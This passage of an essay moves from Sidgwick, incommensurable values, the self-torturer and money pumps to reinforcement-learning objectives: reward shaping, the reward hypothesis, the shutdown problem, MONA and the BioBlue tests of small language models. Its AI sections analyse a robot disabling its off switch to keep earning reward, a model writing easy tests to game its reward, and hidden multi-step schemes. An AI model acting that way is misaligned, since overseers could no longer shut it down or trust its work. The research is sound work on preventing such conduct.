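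The scalar view also works where there is no best option. The usual definition implies that the owner of the wine acts wrongly whatever day she chooses, since she could always have done better. Norcross can say that day 1,000 is better than day 10 and worse than day 1,001 without having to call any of these choices right or wrong.

Critics object that morality has to include requirements about what people do. On a ranking, it is better for the woman to give 11 per cent than 10, and better still to give 12, but she is never required to give anything. The ranking seems to leave out obligation, which many philosophers take to be the distinctive subject of morality. Mill, whom utilitarians usually follow, wrote in *Utilitarianism* that people do not call an action wrong unless they think the person deserves some kind of punishment for it, if only from his own conscience.

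Norcross replied that a ranking does guide people, because someone who knows that one action is better than another has a reason to choose it, and a stronger reason when the difference is larger. In his view, being told that she is also required to choose it would give her no additional reason. He treats blame and punishment as further actions to be judged by their results, so it may be useful to blame people who give nothing and praise those who give 10 per cent, even if no deep fact separates the two groups. In *Morality by Degrees* he adds that ordinary talk of right and wrong can still be true, because speakers usually have a particular alternative in mind as the standard of comparison.

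This reply is convincing about charity but less so about cruelty. Suppose a man tortures someone for fun, and a rich woman declines to make a donation that would have prevented an equal amount of suffering. If each did worse than they could have by the same amount, the scalar view ranks their failures equally. Norcross can explain why it is more useful to blame the torturer, but most people think the torturer deserves the blame whether or not it does any good.

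If those people are right, a ranking of actions also needs a rule about requirements, such as that nobody may torture anyone for fun, or that people must give at least a tenth of their income. Neither rule refers to a best state of existence. Even the demanding rule that people must always do the most good they can refers only to the best action open to them at the time, which they can find by comparing their options.

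## Whether different goods need one common measure

Options are harder to compare when they offer goods of different kinds, such as knowledge and friendship. Sidgwick dropped Green's demand that a person possess the good all at once, but he still thought that anyone who values several things for their own sake needs a single standard for weighing them, and that only happiness could provide it. Other philosophers think people can choose well even if their ranking leaves some pairs of options uncompared.

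### Sidgwick's search for a standard

Early in *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick notes that judging someone's conduct to be good does not settle whether to prefer that good to others, and that a standard for comparing goods "has still to be sought". He offers one in Book III, chapter 14, where he considers people who value truth, beauty, freedom and virtue for their own sakes.

Part of Sidgwick's case is that ordinary opinion already uses happiness as a standard. He thinks people commend ideals such as knowledge and virtue roughly in proportion to the pleasure they produce. Scientists win most respect when their discoveries prove useful, and both sides of the dispute over vivisection argued mainly on utilitarian grounds. Someone may cultivate even virtue so fanatically that he neglects other conditions of happiness. Sidgwick expects readers to agree that we should then use the general happiness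 to decide how far to cultivate it.

This is weaker evidence than he thought. A person who values knowledge for itself can still object to experiments on live animals, because she also thinks suffering is bad. And people may enjoy truth and beauty because they already think them worth having. Value and pleasure would then go together even if pleasure did not make these things valuable.

Sidgwick's other argument is a challenge to his opponents:

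1. People who value truth, beauty, freedom and virtue for their own sakes sometimes have to choose between them.
2. They also have to decide how far to pursue each of them when it would cause pain or cost them pleasure.
3. So, unless happiness is worth nothing, they need a standard that compares these goods with one another and with happiness.
4. Happiness can be that standard, if each good deserves pursuit only as far as it adds to happiness.
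5. Sidgwick could neither find nor construct another systematic standard that he thought deserved serious consideration.

Suppose a foundation can pay for either a history of a dead language or a public garden. If the history would give its few readers 30 units of happiness and the garden would give its visitors 40, the foundation should pay for the garden. It can decide this without working out how much beauty a given amount of truth is worth.

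The challenge is fair, but needing a standard does not guarantee that a correct one exists, or that the only one available is correct.

### Rawls on dominant ends

Rawls (1999), in the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice*, thinks that the need for a general method of choice explains hedonism's appeal. He imagines a hedonist who wants a method that people can apply to their own choices, that covers every choice, and that lets them find the best option whenever they have enough information. A dominant end, such as contemplation on one reading of Aristotle, would provide such a method, because every question would then be about the means to that end.

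The hedonist looks for this end by elimination. Happiness can't be the end if it consists in carrying out a sensible plan of life, since a person has to choose the plan first. Wealth and power are more definite, but anyone who sacrificed everything else to them would seem inhuman. Ignatius Loyola, the founder of the Jesuits, made serving God the dominant end and told people to prefer health to sickness only for the sake of that end. But God's intentions are often unclear, so a believer still has to weigh one consideration against another. That leaves pleasant feeling, which people get from all kinds of activity and which seems measurable.

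Rawls objects that the hedonist gains this definiteness by distorting what people value. If pleasure is a particular quality of feeling with a measurable intensity and duration, caring only about pleasure is as unbalanced as caring only about money. A person who did so would treat her own talents and attachments as "so many materials for obtaining pleasant experiences". If pleasure instead means any feeling that people find preferable, which is close to Sidgwick's definition, they cannot measure it before working out what they prefer. Rawls suspects that Sidgwick rejected the narrower meaning but relied on it when he used pleasure to weigh knowledge against beauty.

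He adds that pleasant feelings also conflict with one another. People have to choose between short, intense pleasures and long, mild ones, and decide how much pleasure makes up for a pain. The poet Petrarch said that a thousand pleasures were not worth one pain.

A hedonist can reply, as Sidgwick did, that people can measure their pursuits by happiness without pursuing only happiness. A violinist who never thinks about pleasure while practising can still ask once a year whether the practice is good for her and her family. If her feelings conflict, she can settle the matter by considering which stretches of experience she would trade for others. Petrarch's remark gives an exchange rate of this kind, though an unusual one.

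This answers the charge of fanaticism, but only part of the charge of distortion. Suppose the violinist could replace her oldest friendship with a new one that would be slightly more enjoyable for everyone concerned. By the hedonist's measure, the exchange is an improvement, but many people would think the measure leaves something out. She also sets the exchange rates by her own judgment, so Rawls is right that hedonism does not spare her from deciding what she prefers.

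Rawls accepts that some choices have no determinate answer. A tourist who wants to see both the most famous church in Christendom and the most famous museum may be unable to decide between Rome and Paris. She can describe her wishes more exactly to see whether one city satisfies more of them, but she may simply have to choose. Rawls thinks such gaps do little harm once principles of justice have settled what people owe one another. But Sidgwick wanted a standard for public questions too, and one of his own examples was vivisection. Rawls says people generally believe that principles of justice do not govern the treatment of animals. If that is right, those principles would not settle the question of vivisection.

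### Ranking without a common measure

People can compare options good by good, as the woman with the job offers compared hers year by year, and prefer one that is better in some respect and worse in none. Suppose a town council scores three proposals for what they would add to knowledge and beauty:

| Proposal | Knowledge | Beauty |
|---|---|---|
| Museum | 6 | 4 |
| Museum with a sculpture garden | 6 | 6 |
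| Concert hall | 3 | 8 |

The museum with a garden is better than the museum without one. The rule doesn't rank the concert hall against either museum, because the hall would do more for beauty and less for knowledge.

Such gaps become more common as the number of goods increases. If scores for different goods are unrelated and the two options never tie, the chance that one option scores higher on every good is 1/2 with two goods, 1/4 with three and 1/16 with five.

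A rough exchange rate can be enough to rank some of the unranked pairs. Suppose the councillors agree only that a point of knowledge is worth at least one point of beauty and at most two. The museum with a garden has 3 more points for knowledge than the concert hall and 2 fewer for beauty, so it is better by between 1 and 4 points of beauty. The council can prefer it to the hall without agreeing on an exact rate. The museum without a garden could be anything from 1 point worse than the hall to 2 points better, so the council still can't rank those two.

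The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two things incommensurable if no scale can measure how much better one is than the other. They are incomparable if no positive relation, such as "better" or "equally good", holds between them. Incomparable things are always incommensurable, but people can correctly judge that one thing is better than another even if nothing could measure the difference. Sidgwick asked how people could compare different goods and answered with a way of measuring them, but people may not need a measure to compare goods.

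### Two careers and a pay rise

The small-improvement argument is meant to show that some gaps in a ranking would remain even for people who knew everything relevant, whereas a hedonist might say that every gap is due to ignorance. Ronald de Sousa gave an early version in "The Good and the True" (*Mind*, 1974). In his example, a fairly virtuous wife hesitates over a man's offer of $1,000 to spend an adulterous weekend with him, and she still hesitates when he raises it to $1,500.

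Joseph Raz's example of a choice between careers in law and music leads to the same argument:

1. For a certain woman, a successful career as a lawyer would be neither better nor worse than a successful career as a clarinettist.
2. The same legal career with an extra £500 a year would be slightly better than the original one.
3. The better-paid legal career would still not be better than the musical one.
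4. If the original two careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other.
5. So the original two careers are not equally good either.

The fourth step is the reasoning that ruled out a tie between the two policies that forever take turns in the lead. The third step is harder to defend. Someone with two large jars of coins may be unable to tell which holds more, even after a coin is added to one of them, but one jar does hold more unless the numbers are equal. If each career would contain some amount of happiness, the woman's hesitation may show only that she can't estimate the amounts closely enough. To use the argument against Sidgwick, an opponent has to know that the better-paid legal career isn't better. Being unable to see that it is better isn't enough.

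Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, thinks that people sometimes do know this. In one of her cases, a person compares the taste of a cup of coffee with the taste of a cup of tea. She has just tried both and seems to have all the evidence she needs, so mere ignorance is a less plausible explanation. Broome has suggested another explanation, that "better" is vague and hard cases are on its borderline, as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

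Chang argues that two things can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such things "on a par". Mozart is comparable with a very bad sculptor, since Mozart was clearly more creative. A series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, could lead from the bad sculptor to Michelangelo. If such a small difference can never make comparable artists incomparable, then Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too. Chang recognises that this resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain of sand never turns a heap into something else, but she argues that her cases are not merely borderline.

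A person choosing a career may not need to know which of these accounts is right. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude in *Small amendment arguments* that such arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice. The woman can reject the worse-paid legal career, because a better one is available, and choose either of the others.

### Options that nothing beats

Sen's *Reason and Justice* distinguishes optimal options from maximal ones. An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other, and maximal if no other option is better. Among the three careers, the better-paid legal career and the musical one are both maximal, but neither is optimal because neither is at least as good as the other.

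Sen uses the story of Buridan's ass, which starves because it can't decide between two haystacks, to show why a maximal option can be enough. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, but both are maximal because no other option is better. Starving is worse than eating either one, so the donkey should eat one of them.

A finite list of options always has at least one maximal option if the ranking never goes in a circle. Someone can start with any option and move to a better one whenever there is one. She never returns to an option she has left, since that would complete a circle, so she must eventually reach one with no better alternative.

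Sen's rule gives more guidance when the ranking is more complete. Gray's *Optimization and Maximization* illustrates the rule with someone who can't rank saving a human life against winning a sum of money. For that person, taking the money is maximal as long as no larger prize is available. The fault is in the person's ranking, and Sen's rule does not correct it. Sidgwick's demand for a standard makes sense in such cases, because if people leave too many pairs unranked, almost any action will be maximal.

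### The self-torturer

A common measure also protects people who make a long series of small choices. Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man attached to a device that passes electric current through his body. As *Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2011) describes it, the device has settings from 0 to 1,000, and the man can't feel the difference between neighbouring ones, although some settings are excruciating. Once a week he can try them all before deciding whether to move up by one. He gets $10,000 for each increase, according to The Varsity's *What's a self-torturer to do* (2009), but he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

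Each week the man prefers the next setting, which feels the same as the current one and pays more. By the end he has $10 million and would gladly give it all back to return to setting 0. Each of the first thousand settings is worse than the next, and the last is worse than setting 0, so his preferences are circular and no setting is maximal.

This can't happen to someone who gives each setting a value on one scale and always prefers the higher value. If v(n) is the value of stopping at setting n, the gains from the separate steps add up to the gain from the whole series:

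[v(1) − v(0)] + [v(2) − v(1)] + … + [v(1000) − v(999)] = v(1000) − v(0)

If the whole series makes him worse off, at least one step must make him worse off. Suppose each payment is worth 1 unit and setting n causes n²/500 units of pain. The 250th step then adds 0.998 units of pain and the 251st adds 1.002, so he should stop at 250. By then he has gained 250 units from the money and lost 125 to pain. If he went on to setting 1,000, he would end up 1,000 units worse off than when he started.

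These figures assume that a step can add pain without the man noticing. That is awkward for a hedonist who, like Sidgwick, defines pleasures and pains by how they seem to the person feeling them. But if neighbouring settings were exactly equally painful, the thousandth setting would hurt no more than setting 0. The hedonist can answer that comparing two neighbouring settings is a poor test of whether they hurt equally. The man may be unable to tell 40 from 41, but if he can tell 41 from 10 but not 40 from 10, he has some evidence that 41 hurts more. A measure of pain would then have to include differences that he could discover only indirectly.

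Quinn thought the self-torturer should choose an acceptable stopping point and stick to it. *The Real Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* explains that the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality forbids this because, when he reaches that point, he still prefers the next setting and can still have it. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, points out that people often face the same predicament: repeating an action does significant harm, although each repetition does very little. One approach he considers is to ask when it is rational to revise an earlier intention. The self-torturer knew in advance that he would want to go on, so he learns nothing new at his stopping point and seems to have little reason to abandon his plan.

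In "Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer" (2012), Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman compared the man's aim of avoiding serious pain with projects such as writing a book. A writer can take one more day off without ruining the book, but she will never finish it if she takes every day off. On their view, she can have reason to work today even though she would prefer a day off and taking it wouldn't harm the project. Their view requires some idea of an acceptable result, but not an exact rate of exchange between pain and money.

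### Gaps and sure losses

A ranking with gaps can allow a similar loss even if it contains no cycle. Suppose the self-torturer leaves neighbouring settings unranked but still judges 0 to be better than 1,000. He could move up every week without choosing a setting he judges worse than his current one, and still end up worse off than when he began.

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) argues from losses of this kind that rational preferences have no gaps. Suppose the woman has an offer from an orchestra and can't rank it against a post at a law firm, even if £100 or £200 is added to or taken from either one. She might exchange the orchestra's offer for the law firm's, then exchange that for the orchestra's offer minus £100. Neither exchange gives her something worse than what she gives up, but she ends up £100 worse off than if she had refused both.

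She doesn't have to make either exchange, so this example alone doesn't show that her preferences condemn her to a loss. Gustafsson argues that she should refuse the first, because it could leave her worse off and could not lead to anything she prefers to the offer she already has. He then shows that this caution can make her lose money. Suppose an agent will make the following offers in order, she knows all of them in advance, and accepting one ends the negotiation:

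1. She can have the orchestra post for a fee of £100.
2. She can have the orchestra post for a fee of £200.
3. She can have the law post for nothing.
4. She must choose between the orchestra post for nothing and the law post for £100.

She reasons backwards from the end. At the fourth stage she might choose either post. So she would accept the third offer, because refusing it might lead her to pay £100 for the same law post and could not get her anything she prefers. At the second stage, therefore, she might pay £200 for the orchestra post or wait for the law post. Refusing the first offer could cost her another £100 and could not get her anything she prefers, so she accepts it. She pays £100 for a post she could have had for nothing by refusing three offers.

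Gustafsson's conclusion requires only that a person can rank any two options when she compares them. She doesn't need to have an opinion about every possible pair beforehand, just as a calculator can work out a sum without having stored the answer.

*There are no coherence theorems* replies that money-pump arguments depend on substantive assumptions, so they aren't mathematical theorems, and that one of these assumptions is probably false. Critics usually dispute the assumption that only the options still available should affect what a person chooses. Suppose the woman instead makes it a rule never to accept anything worse than an offer she has refused. If she refuses the law post when it is free, she won't later pay £100 for it, so she will take the orchestra post at the fourth stage. If she refuses to pay £100 for the orchestra post, she won't pay £200. She can therefore refuse the first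 offer, knowing that she will get one of the two posts for free.

Gustafsson objects that an offer she can no longer accept is like money already spent, and should not affect her next choice. This objection would be serious if the rule required her to act against her preferences, as Quinn's plan requires of the self-torturer, but here the rule only settles a choice her preferences leave open. At the fourth stage she doesn't prefer the law post to the orchestra post, so she gives up nothing she prefers by basing her choice on her earlier refusal.

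Following this rule need not give her a complete ranking in practice. She could take the orchestra post in one negotiation and the law post in another, even if the post she turned down each time had offered £100 more.

Even if gaps were irrational, that would not show that happiness is the right measure. Someone who treats a unit of knowledge as worth three units of happiness has no gap between them, and neither does someone who treats a unit of happiness as worth three units of knowledge. Rawls makes a related point about economists' utility functions, which assign numbers to match a consistent person's preferences. Because the numbers are derived from her preferences, she can't use them to decide what to prefer.

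## Choosing objectives for AI systems that act over time

Economists derive utility numbers from preferences that a person already has. In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a designer first sets the numbers by deciding what to reward, and training then changes the system until it acts in ways that earn more reward. Designers therefore have to choose whether the system should reach a goal, maximize total reward or maximize average reward, and a bad choice can soon show up in the system's behavior.

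Rewards are summed in the same way as happiness, but the comparison with ethics is only an analogy. A reward is a number that a designer assigns to an event, and it need not be good for the system or anyone else.

### States, rewards and returns

A state describes the system's situation, such as a cleaning robot's position and battery charge. At each step the system takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward, which is a single number. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time. Designers often discount later rewards by a factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1, so the return is R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ and so on.

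Suppose a designer wants the cleaning robot to go back to its dock. She gives it a reward of 1 each time it enters the dock and nothing for leaving. The robot starts just outside, and going in or out takes one step. In ten steps it can enter and leave five times, for a total reward of 5, but if it goes in and stays there, it gets only 1.

Different kinds of objective favour different policies here:

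- If the robot has to reach a final state, being in the dock at the end, it should go in and stay. A robot that goes in and out has just left again on the tenth step.
- If it has to accumulate reward, going in and out is better, by 5 to 1. Discounting at 0.9 reduces the 5 to about 3.4, but going in and out still wins.
- If it has to keep a high average, going in and out is better again. It earns 0.5 a step for as long as it continues, while the average for staying falls from 0.1 towards zero.

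Totals and averages can also disagree, because a single bonus at the start would raise the robot's total but not its long-run average.

The first objective resembles the kind of end Green demanded, because there is a point at which the robot has achieved it. The second resembles Sidgwick's sum, which people attain in successive parts. The third doesn't fit either man's view well, though it somewhat resembles Green's description of people who want to go on living enjoyably and don't count their pleasures.

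A designer can make reaching the dock a special case of accumulating reward by giving a reward of 1 for the first docking and none afterwards. The highest possible return is then 1, and every policy that reaches the dock earns it. She can't turn endless accumulation into a goal to be reached, because no state completes it. So accumulation, Sidgwick's kind of end, is more general, at least formally.

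### Rewarding progress

A system that receives no reward until it reaches a distant goal may wander for a long time before it learns anything. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way, a practice called reward shaping. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a system to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a particular place. In their first experiments they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it rode around the starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

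Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) reduce the problem to four places in a row with the goal beyond the last. Each move between places has a reward of −1, and reaching the goal has a reward of 100. If the designer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, a move forward earns 2 and a move back still loses 1, so each round trip between neighbouring places earns 1. A bicycle that starts at the first place and goes straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. If it makes 50 round trips first, it earns 156. Riding back and forth for ever eventually earns more than any plan that finishes, however late, so never finishing is the best plan here, whereas waiting for ever was the worst plan with the wine that improves every day.

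The designer can fix this by subtracting 3 for every move back. A round trip then earns 2 − 4 = −2, the same as before the designer added anything. Subtracting 1 each time the cleaning robot leaves its dock works the same way. Going in and out for ten steps now earns 0, while going in and staying earns 1.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a general result about such payments. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. For a move from s to s′ she adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward. Without discounting, the extra rewards over n steps are:

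[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

The terms in the middle cancel, as the self-torturer's weekly gains did, so a detour can't earn extra shaping reward. Under the theorem's conditions, shaping of this form never changes which policies are best. Ng and his co-authors also proved that any shaping reward without this form will, in some environment, make a worse policy come out best.

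The conditions matter because the last potential, Φ(sₙ), doesn't cancel. If the robot's day ends after ten steps wherever it is, the extra rewards add up to 1 when it finishes in the dock and 0 when it doesn't. That could distort its behaviour if the designer wanted clean floors. In the undiscounted case, the theorem therefore assumes that every policy eventually leads to the same final state.

With discounting and no fixed end, the last term shrinks to zero. If γ is 0.9, the robot gets 0.9 for entering the dock, loses 0.1 for each step it stays there, and loses 1 for leaving. These extra rewards add up to zero whether it leaves at once or stays forever. If it leaves at once, the loss of 1 comes one step after the gain of 0.9, so it is discounted to 0.9. If it stays forever, the discounted losses of 0.1 per step also add up to 0.9.

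Potentials are useful because they speed up learning. Klassen explains that the ideal potential for a state is the return that the best policy would earn from there, so designers try to estimate it. In one grid experiment, a robot's moves succeeded 80 per cent of the time and each step had a reward of −1, so the estimate was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8. An inaccurate estimate doesn't change the order of the policies, because shaping with any potentials lowers the value of every policy from a given state by the same amount.

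Green thought that a criterion had to measure whether an action brings people nearer to the end. In this case, a measure of nearness helps the AI system learn but does not affect which policies are better. This result has been proved for rewards, but it supports Sidgwick only by analogy, since Green could deny that the human good is a sum of anything.

### When preferences amount to a sum of rewards

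The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, that everything people mean by goals and purposes can be understood as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether this is true depends on what "goals and purposes" means. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) made the question precise by asking when a designer's preferences can be expressed as such a sum.

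They consider preferences between histories, which are finite records of what a system observed and did, and between gambles over histories. They also require the reward for each step to depend only on that step, a condition known as the Markov property. Such a reward exists exactly when the preferences meet five conditions, roughly as follows:

1. The designer can compare any two gambles, even if she judges them equally good.
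2. Her preferences never go in a circle.
3. If she prefers one gamble to another, she still prefers it after mixing both with the same third gamble in the same proportions.
4. If B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. If the same first step is put in front of two histories, the difference in value between them is multiplied by a number from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step.

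Decision theorists had long used the first four conditions to derive expected utility. The fifth is new, and it is a form of separability over time. Suppose one future is better than another by 10 units, and the number for an hour's charging is 0.9. After an hour's charging, the first future must be better by 9, whatever the two futures contain. If t is the first step and h is the history that follows it, the value of the whole is:

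u(t, then h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

This formula covers several familiar objectives. The value is a plain total if γ(t) is always 1, and a discounted total if it is always 0.9. If γ(t) is 0 for some step, nothing after that step counts, as when a game ends. For endless runs, Bowling and colleagues use a version of the overtaking rule, which leaves two policies unranked if their totals keep overtaking each other forever.

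Without the fifth condition, a designer can still write her preferences as a sum by defining each step's reward as the change it makes to the value of the whole history. But she may then need to remember the entire history to calculate the next reward. The extra entry for saving a marriage had the same drawback, since nobody could assign it before knowing how the marriage turned out.

Some reasonable objectives break one of the conditions. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject goals that can't be compared or measured on one scale. A designer who can't rank mercy against justice can still assign each a number, but she is then deciding how they compare rather than discovering it.

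Safety limits can violate the third condition. Suppose an automated taxi should earn as much as it can while meeting a safety standard on average. The slow route earns 1 and just meets the standard. The fast route earns 10 but falls 1 point short, so the designer prefers the slow route. Parking earns nothing and is 1 point safer than the standard. If the taxi tosses a coin between the fast route and parking, it meets the standard and earns 5 on average. A coin toss between the slow route and parking also meets the standard, but earns only 0.5 on average. The designer therefore prefers the coin toss with the fast route, so mixing each route with parking has reversed her preference. Bowling and colleagues give a similar but more abstract example.

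Aversion to risk can violate the fifth. In another of their examples, a system receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. If the designer cares enough about avoiding variation in the total, the system should choose whichever number it did not receive. The right choice then depends on what has already happened, as it did for the woman who wanted a guarantee of one good year.

### Tasks that no such reward expresses

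Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markov reward can express certain simple tasks. In one, a robot on a grid has to keep moving in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. A reward based only on the robot's square and its next move can't express this task, because whether a move to the right continues or changes the robot's direction depends on its previous move.

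Another of their examples is easier to check by arithmetic. Suppose a robot goes back and forth between a kitchen and a hall. It can play music or stay quiet in each room, and the designer wants music in exactly one. Call the rewards for music and quiet in the kitchen k₁ and k₀, and those in the hall h₁ and h₀.

1. The acceptable policies earn k₁ + h₀ and k₀ + h₁ on each round.
2. The unacceptable ones, with music in both rooms or in neither, earn k₁ + h₁ and k₀ + h₀.
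3. Each pair adds up to k₁ + k₀ + h₁ + h₀.
4. So the two acceptable policies can't both earn more than the two unacceptable ones, whatever the four numbers are.

The value of music in one room depends on what the robot does in the other. Discounting doesn't resolve this difficulty, because it only changes how much weight the hall gets.

Abel and colleagues tested 200 random tasks in each of several settings, using small environments that typically had four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, some tasks had no suitable reward. They also gave an efficient method that finds a suitable reward for a given task or determines that none exists. But the method requires knowledge of the environment, and they proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of two environments even when no single reward works in both.

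Later work has made these failures look less fundamental. Abel and several co-authors showed in 2022 that expanding the description of the state solves the two-room problem. If the state records what the robot did in the previous room, the designer can give it a reward of 1 for doing something different. The drawback is that the system has more states to learn about.

Another approach is to use several rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that some set of rewards can always pick out the acceptable policies, if each policy specifies exactly one action in every state. The designer could give the robot one score for music and another for quiet, and accept only policies that earn at least 1 on both in each round. This approach doesn't require a single measure, but according to Bowling and colleagues, the extra flexibility always violates at least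 one of their conditions.

Bowling and colleagues also dismiss counterexamples such as a designer who wants a robot to behave well in a room it will never enter. Two policies that differ only in that room produce the same history, so no reward for what happens can distinguish them. Whether this is a defect depends on what the designer may reasonably care about. Shaver raised a similar question about dispositions that people never use, and Sidgwick would have sided with Bowling on that question.

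### Objectives with no finish

If a system earns a positive reward for every hour it works, it can earn more by working longer. Suppose a robot earns 1 unit of reward an hour and its owners plan to switch it off after ten hours. It could give up 3 units of reward to disable the switch and then run for a hundred hours, earning 97 instead of 10. With a discount factor of 0.9 an hour, disabling the switch and running forever is worth 10 − 3 = 7, compared with about 6.5 for accepting shutdown. With a factor of 0.8, disabling the switch is worth 2 and accepting shutdown about 4.5. So discounting may remove the incentive to keep running, but only if it is steep enough.

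These sums show which policy would earn the most, but not that training would find it or that a trained system would aim at reward. The incentive also reverses when the reward is negative, since a system that loses 1 at every step until it finishes does best to finish quickly.

A designer could instead set a target that the system can complete, such as making 500 parts, and give a reward of 1 for meeting it. The system then gains nothing by making more parts, but it may still gain by checking that it has made enough. If another count would raise the probability that there are 500 parts from 99 to 99.9 per cent, it would add 0.009 to the expected reward, and there may always be another check to do. Subtracting 0.01 from the reward for each hour the system runs would make this count not worth doing if it took an hour. The disadvantage of a fixed target is that the designer has to decide in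 advance how much is enough, and the system stops there even when more would be useful.

A balanced target penalises too much of a quantity as well as too little. A heating system might lose 1 unit for each degree by which a room differs from 20°C, so that 25°C is as bad as 15°C. Such a target limits how far a system should push a quantity, but not how long it should run. If the designer stops counting rewards when the heating system is off, switching it off can never lower its return, because its rewards are never above zero. If she keeps counting the room's temperature, the system has a reason to stay on.

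The philosopher Elliott Thornley deals with running time more directly in "The Shutdown Problem" (2024). He proposes training systems to have preferences only between runs of the same length. The robot would prefer a ten-hour run with more cleaning to a ten-hour run with less, but would have no preference between any ten-hour run and any hundred-hour run. It would then have no reason to give up anything to delay being switched off.

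The robot's lack of preference between runs of different lengths can't be ordinary indifference. If every ten-hour run were exactly as good as one particular hundred-hour run, all ten-hour runs would be equally good, and the robot would have no reason to clean well. Thornley's systems therefore need incomplete rankings, which violate the first of Bowling's conditions. In "Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice" (2024), he and his co-authors trained simple systems to collect coins on a grid, where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They reduced the reward when a system repeated a run length it had chosen before. The systems learned to vary the length of their runs while still collecting coins effectively.

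The proposal has a practical drawback, because a flat battery also ends a run. A robot with no preference about how long it runs has no reason to give anything up to recharge, so its owners would have to arrange for recharging separately. Collecting coins on a grid is also much simpler than the work of a system that can make plans its designers did not foresee.

### Scoring each step by an overseer's foresight

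Another way to control what a system does over time is to stop training it on distant results. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proposed such a method in *MONA* (2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It scores each action on its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Training maximises that score one step at a time, so later rewards never count in favour of an earlier action.

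In one MONA experiment, a language model first writes tests for a program and then writes the program, which has to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach the model to write easy tests. Suppose easy tests lead to a later reward of 10 and thorough tests to a later reward of 6. A system trained on the total reward should write easy tests. Under MONA, an overseer might give easy tests 1 and thorough tests 4, so the system should write thorough tests, even though it will earn less in the next step. Other experiments covered hidden reasoning by language models and interference with a sensor on a grid.

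*MONA* describes the overseer's approval as a kind of reward shaping, but unlike a potential, the approval is meant to change the best policy. A potential leaves the best policy unchanged, so if easy tests were best before, they would still be best. The approval can change the best policy because it comes from someone's judgment of what would be useful and doesn't have to predict the reward. If the overseer perfectly predicted the highest reward the system could go on to earn, including any from cheating, maximising one step at a time would lead back to the easy tests.

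The system has little to gain from a plan the overseer can't follow, because the early steps won't earn approval. This protects against hidden schemes but also rules out good plans that the overseer doesn't recognise as good. It also doesn't prevent the system from cheating within a single step, which *MONA* treats as an easier problem to fix. Like the comparison Sidgwick described, the overseer's task is to judge how much an action improves the prospects, not how close it brings them to perfection.

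### Language models with more than one target

Mathematical results about rewards don't predict what a language model will do when told to keep two quantities in balance. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) tested this behavior in Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, two small models released in 2024. The study used four simple tasks, each in trials of 100 steps, with ten trials for each model.

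Both models mostly kept a single quantity close to its target despite random changes. With two quantities, they often did well at first and then let one run far beyond its limit. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept both quantities within 12 units of a target of 100 for the first 42 steps. It then kept adding to the second quantity, which ended 227 units too high, while the first ended only 5 units too high. In another trial, its additions rose from 15 to 35 in increments of 5 and reached 325 by the 99th step. The second quantity finished almost 11,000 units above its target.

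In another task the models had to increase two quantities with diminishing returns, so a balanced increase was best. In one trial Claude 3.5 Haiku at first divided ten units between them, but from the eleventh step it gave all ten to the first. The totals ended at 1,076 and 154. If each total were worth its square root, the two would be worth about 45 together, while an even split of the same amount would be worth nearly 50. An explicit hint to balance the two quantities improved results but did not prevent such failures. With the hint, Claude 3.5 Haiku finished one trial at 659 and 571, but GPT-4o mini finished another at 125 and 1,105.

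The fourth task was to harvest a renewable resource. Claude 3.5 Haiku tended to take too much, which slowed regrowth, while GPT-4o mini tended to take too little. In one trial, GPT-4o mini kept harvesting 2, 3 and then 4 units in rotation while the stock was at its maximum of 20.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose compare the failures to runaway optimisers, systems that pursue one quantity without limit. This fits some of the numbers, but a model that adds 15, 20, 25 and then 30 may instead be continuing a pattern in its own earlier answers. The harvests of 2, 3 and 4 also suggest imitation, since they don't maximise anything. Pihlakas and Kuriakose list self-imitation among several possible explanations, and they say that the models didn't strictly need to see their earlier answers to do the tasks. Repeating the trials without those answers would test this. If the runaway behaviour disappeared, imitation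 would be the better explanation.

The published tables show selected trials without overall failure rates, so they establish that these failures can happen but not how often. Results from two small 2024 models are also weak evidence about the much more capable systems of 2026.

Longer tests with newer systems are beginning to appear. *ReLiveGym* (2026), published in October, runs systems through weeks of replayed events. In one run, a Claude Haiku model that had to deliver a daily digest worked normally for a week, then stayed idle for three weeks before trying to deliver the remaining digests. Like the failures in BioBlue, this one followed a period of good behaviour, but the system did too little instead of too much.
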